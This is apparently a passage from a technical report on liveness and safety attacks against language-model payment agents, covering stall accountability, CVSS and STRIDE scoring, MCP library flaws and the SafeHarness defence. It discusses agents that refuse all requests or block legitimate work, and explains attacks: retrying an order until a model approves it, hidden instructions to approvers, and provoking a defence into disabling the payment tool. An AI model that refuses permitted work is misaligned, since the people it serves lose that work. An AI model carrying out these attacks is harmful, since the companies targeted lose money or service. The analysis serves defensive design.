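- **Silence.** Each guard starts a timer at the beginning of a round and blames the members it has not heard from after 4Δ. During a grace period of 2Δ, anyone can clear a blamed member by passing on a valid message from it. The guards then hold a member responsible if a majority of them, weighted by their stake in the system, still blame it.

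Evidence of silence comes from the guards' reports, which are reliable only if most of the guards are honest and messages between them arrive on time. The procedure is also slow, taking a minute if Δ is ten seconds, and a minute is all the company allows for the whole order.

Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues (2025) determined in *Accountable Liveness* when it is possible to prove who is guilty of causing a stall. The proof must never accuse an honest member, and it should identify a large number of hostile ones. They replace "eventually" with a deadline, because otherwise no stall would ever count as a violation. They also assume that the network is unreliable for at most a fraction x of any sufficiently long period. For protocols that also give the standard guarantees under partial synchrony, they prove that accountability for stalls is possible if and only if x < 1/2 and fewer than half the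 members are hostile. Under ordinary partial synchrony it is impossible, because the network may be unreliable for any length of time. Accountability for conflicting decisions needs neither condition, and suitable protocols can provide it even if all but two members are hostile.

The method identifies hostile members by observing many rounds. In a calm round, when messages arrive on time, a majority never blames an honest member. So if more than half the rounds are calm, any member that a majority blames in more than half of all rounds must be hostile.

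Hostile members can evade this test by taking turns being silent. Suppose a group of 100 has a quorum of 67 and 49 hostile members. It takes 34 silent members to stall a calm round, so each hostile member has to be silent in only 69% of calm rounds. If 51% of rounds are calm, that is about 35% of all rounds. In the other rounds, the attacker can delay honest members' messages so that the group blames the honest members instead, and the test then identifies no one as hostile.

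Lewis-Pye and colleagues close this gap by comparing the groups of blamed members. Leaving aside rounds with a hostile leader, any two calm rounds have at least 34 blamed members each, all from the same 49, so they share at least 19. The method keeps a round only if its blamed group shares at least a sixth of all members, here 17, with each of the blamed groups from at least half of the rounds. Every calm round meets this condition. Each unreliable round that remains shares at least 17 blamed members with a calm round, and those members are all hostile. The remaining rounds therefore have, on average, more than 25 of the 49 hostile members in their blamed groups, so at least one hostile member must be blamed in more than half of these rounds. No honest member can be blamed that often, because honest members are never blamed in calm rounds.

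The full protocol identifies more. If at most m of n members are hostile, the number it can identify comes arbitrarily close to

m − ⌊(1 + x)(m − n/3) / (1 − x)⌋

With 300 members, at most 120 of them hostile, and a network that is unreliable at most a fifth of the time, this gives 90.

These results show a difference between equivocation and silence, but they do not extend to all safety and liveness attacks. An eavesdropper leaves no conflicting signatures, and neither does an approver that signs a single bad approval after reading a hidden instruction. Some safety attacks are therefore at least as hard to attribute as a stall.

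Conflicting signatures are also weaker evidence of hostility when the approver uses a language model. Suppose an honest approver approves an order, crashes before recording its decision, and then receives the same request again. The model may now refuse the order, in which case the approver's key has signed both answers. The signatures still prove that the approver broke the protocol, but not that it is hostile. BlueBottle allows honest members to propose only one checkpoint at each position in the record, even if they later see a competing version. An approver needs a similar rule, enforced by ordinary software that stores the first decision before signing it and never signs another for the same order. With this rule, conflicting signatures indicate a compromise or a software fault, rather than a model answering differently the second time. Without it, a company that automatically excludes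 agents for signing conflicting answers may exclude honest ones.

### Retrying and undoing

Many designers prefer a delay to a wrong payment because a delayed order can often go through on a second attempt, while a company may never recover 5,000 dollars sent to the wrong account. The formal definitions seem to support this preference, since a protocol run can always be continued in a way that satisfies a liveness property, but no continuation can undo a safety violation.

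BlueBottle's recovery procedure reflects this difference. After a stall, the guards agree on at least f + 1 members to exclude, and the rest resume work. In the group of 11 with six hostile members, excluding three of the hostile members leaves eight, of whom five are honest. After conflicting decisions, the remaining members also have to choose which version of the record to keep. They keep everything that a checkpoint has confirmed, but they may discard a transaction that a client relied on after a fast confirmation. Restarting the system does not recover any goods the client has already shipped in return.

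The formal definitions do not measure practical harm. For example, a bank may reverse a wrong payment the same day. Exposure of private data is usually harder to repair than a delay or a wrong payment, because nobody can make an outsider forget an account number.

Retrying is also riskier with a language model than with a conventional program. A deterministic approver that refuses a bad order will refuse an identical request again. But suppose a model wrongly approves a certain bad order 2% of the time. If an attacker submits the order and discards each refusal, the payment agent may keep asking. After 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one approval is about 64%. The attacker has then used retries, which are meant to handle lost messages, to obtain a purchase that the approver would normally refuse. Storing the first decision prevents this too, because the approver can answer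 each repeated request with the stored refusal instead of consulting the model again. This works only if the attacker cannot resubmit the order under a new number.

### The case against separation

The argument that a system can recover by retrying fails when time matters. If a supplier's offer expires at noon, an approval that arrives at 12:01 is worthless. Urquiza and colleagues note that many protocols control access with time-limited tickets, so a delay can invalidate a permission. A cancellation that arrives after the payment may be as costly as a forged order. In each case, a retry delivers the message too late to get the outcome the company needed.

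Agents also act when an expected message doesn't arrive, so an attacker can make a fail-open agent send a payment just by dropping a message. An integrity team that studies only forged and altered messages will miss this attack. An availability team may find the dropped message but record the harm as a delay, even though both teams have done their own tasks correctly.

A third problem is that separate teams can favour one goal at the expense of the other. Suppose the integrity team raises the quorum from seven to nine, which increases the number of equivocators the group can withstand from three to seven. This improves integrity, but the group can now tolerate only one silent approver. If each approver accepts a good order 90% of the time, the share of good orders that fail without any attack rises from 1.3% to 26.4%. Staff may respond by adding an exception that lets urgent orders through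 without a quorum. The stricter quorum could then make the company less safe, because an attacker could use the exception to get a bad order paid.

Researchers have also studied safety more than liveness. They were using computer-assisted analysis of secrecy and authenticity to find attacks on protocols in the 1990s, about two decades before Backes, Dreier and their co-workers published their method for liveness. Much of this delay is due to the difficulty of the mathematics, so it does not show that researchers considered availability unimportant. As a result of the delay, a protocol may have a thorough security proof but no proof that it ever finishes.

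The separate proofs remain valid despite these objections. A single analysis that let the attacker drop every message would be useless for availability, and one that assumed reliable delivery would miss the dropped cancellation. The objections do apply to design decisions, because quorums, timeouts, retries and expiry times each affect both availability and integrity. A company can keep the proofs separate but test every change to these settings against all its rules. For agents built on language models, those tests should include repeated runs with no attacker, because ordinary variation in the answers may be enough to violate an availability requirement.

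## How the two kinds of attack are scored

A company usually finds more weaknesses in its agents than it can fix at once, so it has to decide which to fix first. To inform this decision, analysts use a threat model, which lists the possible attacks, labels each one, and rates it by its potential harm and how easily an attacker could carry it out. Liveness attacks and safety attacks mostly get different labels, but the distinction tends to disappear when the analyst scores the harm as a number.

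### STRIDE, NIST and OWASP labels

STRIDE is probably the best-known set of labels. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised it at Microsoft in 1999, and its name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat.

| Threat | Example at the company | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | An attacker poses as the approver | Safety |
| Tampering | An attacker changes the account number in an order | Safety |
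| Repudiation | The approver denies an approval, and no record proves otherwise | Safety |
| Information disclosure | An attacker copies an order | Safety |
| Denial of service | An attacker floods the payment agent | Liveness |
| Elevation of privilege | The buyer gains the right to approve its own orders | Safety |

Five of the six categories describe safety attacks, so an analyst who spends equal time on each category will spend only a sixth of it on liveness attacks, regardless of how common or harmful they are. The categories also classify attacks by what the attacker does rather than by the result, so an analyst would probably file a dropped cancellation under denial of service, even though it ends in an unwanted payment.

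The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's objective. The 2025 edition of its taxonomy has three objectives that match the classic security goals: availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. For generative models it adds misuse enablement, which means getting a model to do things its owner has forbidden. The availability category is broad enough to include poisoning a model's training data so that the model gets worse at everything. If an attacker did this to the approver, every order might still get a prompt answer, but the approver would approve many orders it should refuse. This is a safety attack, although NIST would classify it as an availability breakdown.

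OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released a top ten for agentic applications in December 2025. One entry is insecure communication between agents, which covers forged, altered and replayed messages. Another is cascading failures, in which one agent's fault spreads to others. None of the ten is named after denial of service, but OWASP's longer catalogue of agentic threats includes "resource overload", and its separate list for language model applications includes "unbounded consumption". A team that checks its agents against the top ten alone could overlook floods and attacks on token budgets.

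Anbiaee and colleagues sort threats to agent protocols into three groups: access control, the supply chain, and "operational integrity and reliability". The last group includes threats to both integrity and availability, so its label does not show which kind of attack an analyst has found.

### Three attacks with a score of 7.5

The usual severity scale for software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Many published scores still use version 3.1, from 2019. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* sets out the formulas (NVD is the National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs). If a flaw affects only resources under the same security authority, which CVSS calls "scope unchanged", they are

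ISS = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

Impact = 6.42 × ISS

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score = Roundup(min(Impact + Exploitability, 10))

C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 for a High loss, 0.22 for a Low one and 0 for none. The other four factors describe where the attack can come from, how complex it is, what privileges it needs and whether it requires a user to act. Roundup rounds the result up to one decimal place.

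Suppose anyone on the internet can make the payment agent stop responding, without logging in and without help from a user. Only availability suffers, and the loss is High:

- ISS = 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 0)(1 − 0.56) = 0.56
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
- Base score = Roundup(7.482) = 7.5

If the flaw instead lets the attacker forge approvals, the 0.56 moves from A to I. If it lets the attacker read every order, the 0.56 moves to C. The three brackets are multiplied together, so their order makes no difference, and all three attacks score 7.5. Version 3.1 rates an attack as high complexity if the attacker has to sit on the network path to drop or alter messages. This lowers the second factor from 0.77 to 0.44 and all three scores to 5.9.

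A company can separate the attacks by stating how much each goal matters to it. It sets a requirement of High, Medium or Low for each goal, which multiplies the corresponding loss by 1.5, 1 or 0.5:

Modified ISS = min(1 − (1 − CR × C)(1 − IR × I)(1 − AR × A), 0.915)

| Attack | Requirement | Modified ISS | Impact | Impact + exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forging or blocking | Medium for the affected goal | 0.56 | 3.595 | 7.482 | 7.5 |
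| Forging | Integrity High | 0.84 | 5.393 | 9.280 | 9.3 |
| Blocking | Availability Low | 0.28 | 1.798 | 5.685 | 5.7 |
| Blocking | Availability High | 0.84 | 5.393 | 9.280 | 9.3 |

The forgery's rating rises from "High" to "Critical", and the blocking attack's falls from "High" to "Medium". The gap of 3.6 points comes entirely from the company's priorities. A hospital whose agents order urgent blood supplies might choose the opposite settings and get the opposite ranking. Outsiders cannot choose these settings for a company, and according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), databases such as NVD typically publish only base scores. A company that sorts its repairs by published score is therefore using base scores, which are the same for both kinds of attack.

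The CVSS definitions of the losses can also be hard to apply. Confidentiality and integrity concern data, while availability concerns the system itself. An attacker who blocks one approval leaves the payment agent available to everyone else. This partial loss is still rated High if it has a "direct, serious consequence", and Low otherwise. A Low rating would reduce the base score from 7.5 to 5.3. Two analysts could easily disagree about a 50-second delay unless they know that the company promises an answer within 60 seconds. The guidance is clearer for a dropped cancellation. FIRST tells analysts to rate the final outcome that an attacker can confidently achieve, so they should rate the unwanted payment, presumably as a loss of integrity, and not the lost message.

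### What version 4.0 changes

Version 4.0 of CVSS replaced the formula with a ranking. The CVSS committee sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 sets, asked experts to compare representatives of the sets, and assigned scores based on the resulting order. Within a set, a combination scores slightly lower for each step below the most severe member.

The three losses to the vulnerable system fall into three groups, which CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ3* labels High, Medium and Low:

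- **High:** confidentiality and integrity are both High.
- **Medium:** at least one of the three losses is High, but not both confidentiality and integrity.
- **Low:** none of the three is High.

Neither a loss of availability alone nor a loss of integrity alone can put a flaw in the top group. A single High loss gives the same score whichever goal it affects, because it is always the same distance below the top of the middle group, where flaws have two High losses and one Low. Compared with "confidentiality Low, integrity High, availability High", a pure forgery is one step lower in confidentiality and two in availability, while a pure blocking attack is one step lower in confidentiality and two in integrity. Both are three steps below the top of the group, as is a pure exposure.

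Versions 3.1 and 4.0 differ in how they score an attack with two High losses. Version 3.1 gives every pair of High losses a 9.1, if the attack is otherwise as easy as the one above. In version 4.0, an attacker who can forge approvals and read orders is in the top group, while one who can forge approvals and shut down the payment agent is in the middle group. The committee may have reasoned that someone who can both read and change everything effectively controls the system. The second attacker may be just as bad for the company, since a payment agent that has stopped responding cannot report the forged payments.

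Version 4.0 also treats an unstated requirement as High, while version 3.1 treats it as Medium. So a company that cares mainly about integrity can no longer raise a forgery's score above its base score, and can only lower the scores of attacks it cares less about.

A High loss of availability may end with the attack or persist after it, and both versions of CVSS rate the two cases alike. Version 4.0 adds an optional Recovery metric, which records whether the service recovers automatically, needs help from a user or cannot be restored by the user. This would distinguish a flood that passes from a deadlock that remains, but FIRST excludes the metric from the score.

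The other addition rates harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to systems that depend on it. OSV's *CVE-2026-27896* (2026), a record in an open database of software flaws, shows why this matters for protocols. The MCP library for the programming language Go ignored capitalization in message field names. The record lists no loss in the library itself but High losses of confidentiality and integrity in other systems, for a score of 7.0. Presumably, a filter that looks for "method" could let "Method" through as harmless, and the library would then act on it.

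### Two flaws in MCP software

CVE numbers identify publicly known software flaws. Two from 2026, both for flaws in official MCP libraries, show how the formulas rank a liveness problem against a safety problem.

NVD's *CVE-2026-0621 Detail* describes a flaw in the TypeScript library, up to version 1.25.1. The library turns certain address templates into search patterns, and a specially written address can make the matching take so long that the server stops responding. The flaw doesn't let an attacker read or change anything. The security company VulnCheck scored it 8.7 under CVSS version 4.0. The score under version 3.1 is 7.5, and the ratings in OSV's *CVE-2026-0621* (2026) match those of the blocking attack worked out above.

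The second flaw allows forged messages. According to *CVE-2026-52869* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the Python library before version 1.27.2 matched requests to sessions by identifier alone, without checking that the sender was the client who had opened the session. Another client with a valid login could therefore insert its own messages if it knew the session's identifier. OSV's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026) rates the losses of confidentiality and integrity as High and the loss of availability as Low.

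| | CVE-2026-0621 | CVE-2026-52869 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Server stops responding | Attacker inserts messages into another client's session |
| What the attacker needs | Access to the server | A login and a session identifier |
| Impact | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| Exploitability | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Base score, version 3.1 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| Score with the company's requirements | 5.7 | 7.5 |

CERT.hr, Croatia's incident response team, gives the impact and exploitability figures in *CVE-2026-0621* and *CVE-2026-52869*. The forging flaw does more harm but is much harder to exploit, so its total score is 7.1, below the blocking flaw's 7.5. The totals alone make the two flaws look nearly equal, although they differ in both impact and exploitability.

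The last row assumes that the company sets integrity to High, confidentiality to Medium and availability to Low. For the forging flaw, the modified ISS would be 1 − 0.44 × 0.16 × 0.89 = 0.937, which exceeds the cap, so the formula uses 0.915. The impact is then 5.874 and the total 7.494. These settings reverse the order, so the company should repair the Python library first.

OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) describes an exposure flaw in the TypeScript library. A server that reused one instance of the library for several clients could send one client's data to another. It also scores 7.1, with a High loss of confidentiality and a Low loss of integrity. The flaw that only blocks service therefore has the highest base score of the three. Three records are too few to show a general tendency, but the same difference may well appear in other records, because sending a harmful request often takes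 less access than reading or imitating someone else's messages.

CVSS does not cover some attacks on agents. FIRST excludes monetary losses from the scope of CVSS, and according to NVD, a CVE record should describe a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A hostile tool that multiplies an order's token bill by 94, but still lets the agent answer correctly and on time, causes none of these losses. CVSS also rates flaws in products, so it does not easily cover an approver that obeys a hidden instruction even though all its software works as designed.

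### One level for three goals

To set its requirements, a company needs some method for deciding how much each goal matters. The US government has had one since 2004 in FIPS 199, a NIST standard for federal information systems. An agency rates the possible loss of each goal separately, as low (a limited adverse effect), moderate (a serious one) or high (a severe or catastrophic one). For the payment agent, the result might be

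{(confidentiality, moderate), (integrity, high), (availability, low)}

This form keeps the two kinds of attack separate. FIPS 200, from 2006, then sets the level of the whole system to the highest of the three ratings, a rule known as the high-water mark. The payment agent and a public price feed with low confidentiality, low integrity and high availability both become high-impact systems, although they need almost opposite protection. The rule classes one of the 27 possible combinations of ratings as low, seven as moderate and 19 as high.

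FIPS 200 justifies the rule on the grounds that a failure of one goal often leads to a failure of another, as when the fail-open agent pays because a message is missing. Even so, the overall level determines which standard set of controls an agency starts from, so two systems with the same level start from the same set even if their ratings for the individual goals differ. NIST's accompanying guidance allows agencies to relax controls that serve only a goal with a lower rating, and the rules for US national security systems keep all three ratings instead of using the high-water mark. Both exceptions require the agency to have kept the original ratings.

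Anbiaee and colleagues apply a similar simplification to agent protocols. Following NIST's guide to risk assessment, they rate each weakness from 1 to 3 for likelihood (L) and from 1 to 3 for impact (I), and multiply:

R = L × I

Risk is the product of likelihood and impact, each scored from 1 to 3. A result of 1 or 2 is low risk, 3 or 4 is medium, and 6 or 9 is high. The product only determines the band, so a 9 is not three times as risky as a 3. Likelihood depends on how weak the design is and how exposed the deployment is. A single impact score covers all three goals, so a severe loss of any one of them scores 3.

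For example, a payment agent might be open to the internet, accept unlimited messages and check no signatures. Flooding it would be easy (L = 3) and would stop all purchases (I = 3), so R = 9. Forging an approval would also be easy (L = 3) and would cause unauthorised payments (I = 3), so R is again 9. These ratings apply only to this careless deployment. Anbiaee and colleagues find that A2A itself has moderate risk during operation, because its login scheme makes abuse harder and limits the damage.

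If the company starts to check signatures, forging becomes unlikely and its risk falls to 1 × 3 = 3, which is medium. The flood stays at 9, since an attacker can send junk messages without a valid signature. The matrix now gives the two attacks different scores, but only because their likelihoods differ.

The single impact level is a problem when a design change alters the kind of harm, as requiring a final confirmation from the buyer does. Without this confirmation, an attacker who drops the buyer's messages can cause unwanted payments, but with it the attacker can only prevent purchases. The table uses an assumed likelihood of 2 in both cases.

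| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Availability | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Single impact level | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

With a single impact level, the company's risk register entry would be the same before and after the change. A manager might conclude that the change had achieved nothing, when it had replaced lost money with lost purchases. The company would also not see that it now needs a different remedy, such as a second network path.

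The matrix has one advantage over CVSS for this comparison, because its impact level partly reflects whether the company can undo the harm. It rates both a reversible loss of integrity and a recoverable loss of service as 2 instead of 3.

### Measuring attacks in experiments

Ratings like these rest on an analyst's judgement of a description, but researchers can also run an attack many times and count the results. The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the attacker reaches its goal. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing that goal. On biology questions, for example, the attacker in He and colleagues' study made groups of agents decline to answer much more often than it changed their answers, so an average of the two rates would not accurately describe either attack.

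A low success rate can also come from an agent that does nothing. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, deal with this problem while testing a defence for the harness, the program around a language model that runs its tools and manages its memory. Their defence has four layers:

1. It filters everything that enters the model's context.
2. It checks each proposed action, with stricter checks for riskier ones.
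3. It limits which tools the agent may use and how often.
4. It saves the state regularly, so that it can return to an earlier point after an attack.

Besides attack success, the researchers report task completion (the share of tasks that get a meaningful response) and utility under attack (the share of attacked tasks that the agent both completes and handles safely). They introduced utility under attack so that "blanket non-response" would not count as safety. An agent that never responded would have an attack success rate of 0%, the best possible, but its task completion and utility under attack would also be 0%.

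They also count the actions that the defence blocks. A high count is neither good nor bad in itself, but together with low completion it suggests that the defence is stopping legitimate work.

The tests used 200 tasks from a public benchmark, five types of attack plus a condition without attacks, and two modes of the model DeepSeek-V3.2. In the simplest arrangement, a single agent in non-thinking mode, the defence lowered attack success from 49.2% to 26.4%. It blocked 1,152 actions, but the completion rate hardly changed (95.3% before, 94.3% after), and utility under attack rose from 45.6% to 67.5%.

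The results were less clear when a second agent reviewed the first one's actions. The table compares the defence to having no protection and to a plain safety policy written into the model's instructions.

| Two agents, non-thinking mode | Attack success | Task completion | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 39.4% | 86.5% | 48.1% |
| Safety policy in the instructions | 29.2% | 91.8% | 62.3% |
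| SafeHarness | 20.2% | 77.9% | 59.4% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the lower completion to unsafe actions that the defence stopped. That probably explains part of it, but the written policy let fewer attacks through than no protection and still completed more tasks. It also scored higher on utility under attack, by 2.9 points here and by 0.8 in the model's thinking mode. SafeHarness does better on attack success, so the choice between the two depends on whether that or useful work matters more.

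Utility under attack also has a weakness, because it can reward an agent for refusing every request. The correct response to 1,265 of the benchmark's 2,000 tasks is to refuse. The judge, another language model, counts a refusal of such a task as safe, and the high completion rates suggest that refusals also count as meaningful responses. If so, an agent that refused every request would be right on about 63% of the full benchmark, more than SafeHarness achieved with two agents. The 200 tasks in the experiment may have a different mix, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But the measure clearly penalises silence more than refusing everything. To detect an agent that refuses everything, researchers have to report completion separately for tasks that the agent could have completed safely.

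All five types of attack in the study try to cause an unsafe action, so the results provide little evidence about liveness attacks. The defence might even create an opportunity for one. When its checks find an unsafe action, it withdraws tools step by step, first destructive ones and then those that use the network. It restores one step after a run of safe actions, for example five. If the payment tool uses the network, an attacker could disable it by provoking two unsafe attempts, and keep it disabled by provoking another at least once in every five actions. This would stop payments to suppliers, even though the money would be safe.

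### Delay and token cost

Researchers usually measure liveness attacks by delay, but an average delay can be badly misleading. Suppose the payment agent answers 80 of 100 orders in ten seconds each during an attack and never answers the other 20. The average delay is ten seconds, the same as on a normal day, because the unanswered orders have no delay to include. The share of orders answered within 60 seconds avoids this problem because every missing answer lowers it.

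The measurements also need a baseline without an attacker. If the agents answer 94% of orders on time normally and 60% during a flood, then 40% of orders are not answered on time during the flood, and the flood accounts for 34 of those 40 percentage points.

Token use needs its own measure because an attack can raise it without changing the answers, as in *Beyond Max Tokens*. Defences also use tokens and can cause delay. The six measures in *SAFEHARNESS* cover neither, although Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter checks require extra model calls. A defence that took 40 seconds to check each order could make the company miss its deadline even without an attack.

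### A score sheet for the company

A company can distinguish the two kinds of attack with a two-part sheet. The first part has a line for each attack, with the attacker's capability, the first property broken and the worst consequence, as in the classification of hard cases, plus a separate rating for each of the three security goals. If the company uses CVSS, it should record the individual ratings and its own requirements next to the score, because readers can't tell from the score alone which goal is at risk.

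The second part compares possible designs by experiment. The figures below are invented and assume 800 good orders and 200 bad ones, to which an attacker has attached forged or manipulated approvals. The team sends the good orders twice, once on a quiet day and once during a flood.

| Measure | Kind | No defence | Signatures and quotas | Refuses everything | Never answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
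| Bad orders paid, of 200 | Safety | 80 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Good orders refused without reason, of 800 | Safety | 8 | 40 | 800 | 0 |
| Good orders with no answer after 60 seconds, quiet day | Liveness | 16 | 24 | 0 | 800 |
| Good orders with no answer after 60 seconds, flood | Liveness | 560 | 120 | 0 | 800 |
| Tokens per good order, quiet day | Cost | 42,500 | 60,000 | 0 | 0 |

The two designs that never pay anyone would do well on the first row alone. The agent that never answers fails both liveness rows. The agent that refuses everything passes them, because a refusal is an answer, and it pays no bad orders, so it fails only the second row. That row is a safety measure because it counts violations of a prohibition, "the payment agent refuses only orders that the approver has refused". Once the company has written this rule down, an agent that refuses everything is unsafe even in the technical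 sense.

The sheet has no total because a figure such as the share of orders handled correctly would depend on the mix of test cases. The agent that refuses everything handles 20% of these 1,000 orders correctly. If the proportion of requests that should be refused matched the benchmark's, the same agent would reach 63%. A company that has to pick one design can instead set a limit for every row and choose the cheapest design that stays within all of them. With limits of 5% for each of the first three rows and 20% for the flood, only the design with signatures and quotas qualifies.

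The sheet should also list the number of trials, especially for rare and expensive failures. If an agent pays none of 200 bad orders, its true payment rate for such orders could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. An attacker who submitted 1,000 of them might then get about 15 paid, costing the company $75,000.
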